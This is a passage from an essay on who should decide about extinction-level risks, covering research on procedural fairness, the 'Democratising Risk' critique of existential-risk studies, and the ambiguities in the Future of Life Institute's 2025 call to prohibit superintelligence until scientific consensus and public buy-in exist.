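Later research suggests that procedures have a limited effect on whether people accept a decision. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found in many experiments that acceptance depended far more on getting the desired outcome than on the procedure. Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien reply in *Process vs. Outcome?* (2022) that people who lose will nearly always be less content than those who win, so researchers should compare losers under different procedures. In their studies, losers considered a decision fairer if citizens had taken part in it. Both findings can be true, because a procedure may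 help somewhat and still leave most losers unhappy.

Citizen involvement can also backfire. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) gave 3,102 Belgians different accounts of a political decision. Compared with a government that consulted no citizens' panel, one that adopted a panel's recommendations received more support, and one that did not adopt them received less.

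Procedure may matter very little to people with strong moral convictions. In 2000, US federal agents seized Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from relatives in Miami to return him to his father. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed the same Americans about the case before and after the raid. People's earlier moral convictions about the case predicted their reactions much better than their earlier judgments of how fair the authorities' procedures were.

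Nobody has tested how people react to a decision-making procedure when they think a decision against them could mean extinction. Someone who believes a decision could kill her children probably won't accept it just because she had three minutes to speak.

### Whose values extinction research reflects

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that a small group with unusual values has dominated the study of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk covers both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The paper points out that this definition would count a fair and sustainable society as an existential catastrophe if it lasted a billion years without major technological progress. Many people would consider such a society a success. The paper also notes that the field is concentrated around Oxford, Cambridge and San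 Francisco and receives much of its money from billionaires.

In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify mass surveillance or permanent emergency powers. They propose separating research on what could kill people from arguments about which futures are best, and having ordinary citizens judge the policies that existential risk researchers recommend.

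Scott Alexander's *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk* (2022) offers a reply to part of this criticism. People who expect a catastrophe within their own lifetimes can want to prevent it without any special concern for the distant future. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. Their criticism therefore has more force against broad definitions of existential risk than against a warning like Coxon's, which was about people alive now. It still applies to the sacrifices that precaution requires, because someone who values trillions of possible future people may be willing to impose much larger ones on people today.

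Cremer and Kemp also claim that democratic groups will judge these risks better. They cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem solvers outperform groups of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does not support such conclusions. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the problem solvers can recognize a better answer when somebody finds one, which outsiders have trouble doing in the dispute about AI. The case for including outsiders is stronger if it rests on their right to a say in the risks they bear.

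Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that researchers rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies, but many of the people most worried about AI now want to stop it.

### A prohibition with two conditions

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Under the proposal, the prohibition would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement did not define either condition or name anyone to decide when they had been met.

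Whoever chooses the voters could decide whether the first condition is met. Suppose it required 90% of experts to agree. If 1,000 AI researchers voted and all but 100 safety researchers agreed, the condition would be met. If the organizers invited only 500 researchers, including the same 100, agreement would fall to 80% and the prohibition would stay.

Experts would also need to know what "safely" means. They might all agree that the chance of extinction was below 1% and still disagree about whether that was safe enough. How much risk to accept is a value judgment, so the first condition gives scientists part of the decision that the second seems to reserve for the public. It would be better to ask scientists how large the risk is and let the public decide whether to accept it.

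Such a rule would also change who benefits from manufactured doubt. Tobacco companies used doubt to delay regulation, but under this rule doubt would keep the prohibition in place. Developers would instead have an incentive to manufacture agreement, for example by funding researchers who consider their systems safe.

Public support is hard to measure too. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, published three days before the statement. It found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either ruled out forever or held back until someone proves that people can control it safely. These positions are quite different, and the institute gives separate figures for them on AI that only matches human experts. For that kind of AI, 40% wanted development halted at least until it was proven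 safe, and 17% wanted it never to happen. If scientists declared it safe, many of the 40% might support it, but the 17% would still object. Poll majorities for slowing AI likewise don't show what would make people willing to go ahead.

Respondents to the same survey also said who should determine the path of advanced AI. International scientific organizations came first, just ahead of national government agencies. Many people might therefore hand much of the decision back to experts if they were given a say.

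A citizens' assembly could explore this better than a poll. Organizers choose its members by lottery, which avoids much of the self-selection in *GM Nation?*, and give them time to question experts. Cremer and Kemp note that climate assemblies have recommended far-reaching measures, and that people often become more concerned as they study a danger.

Early public consultations on AI have not produced a verdict on extinction or shown what chance of catastrophe participants would accept. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit working with OpenAI, had about 1,000 Americans rank statements about AI risks. A leading concern was relying too much on a technology that people do not understand. That November, the 11 members of Britain's People's Panel on AI followed events around the Bletchley summit and called for an international body to govern AI, with citizens involved. A citizens'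 assembly could say what chance of catastrophe it would accept, although its answer might depend heavily on which experts the organizers invited.

A British assembly also can't consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Brazil, who would die in the same catastrophe. If every country had to approve the development of superintelligence, any one government could block it, and the same would be true of a prohibition. A worldwide majority vote would avoid these vetoes, but the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would be unlikely to accept the result.

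As a practical compromise, governments agreed that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer would take effect once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, had ratified it. A similar rule for AI, based on shares of the world's computing power, would give the United States a veto, because it has well over a third. It would also give countries with no large data centers almost no say.
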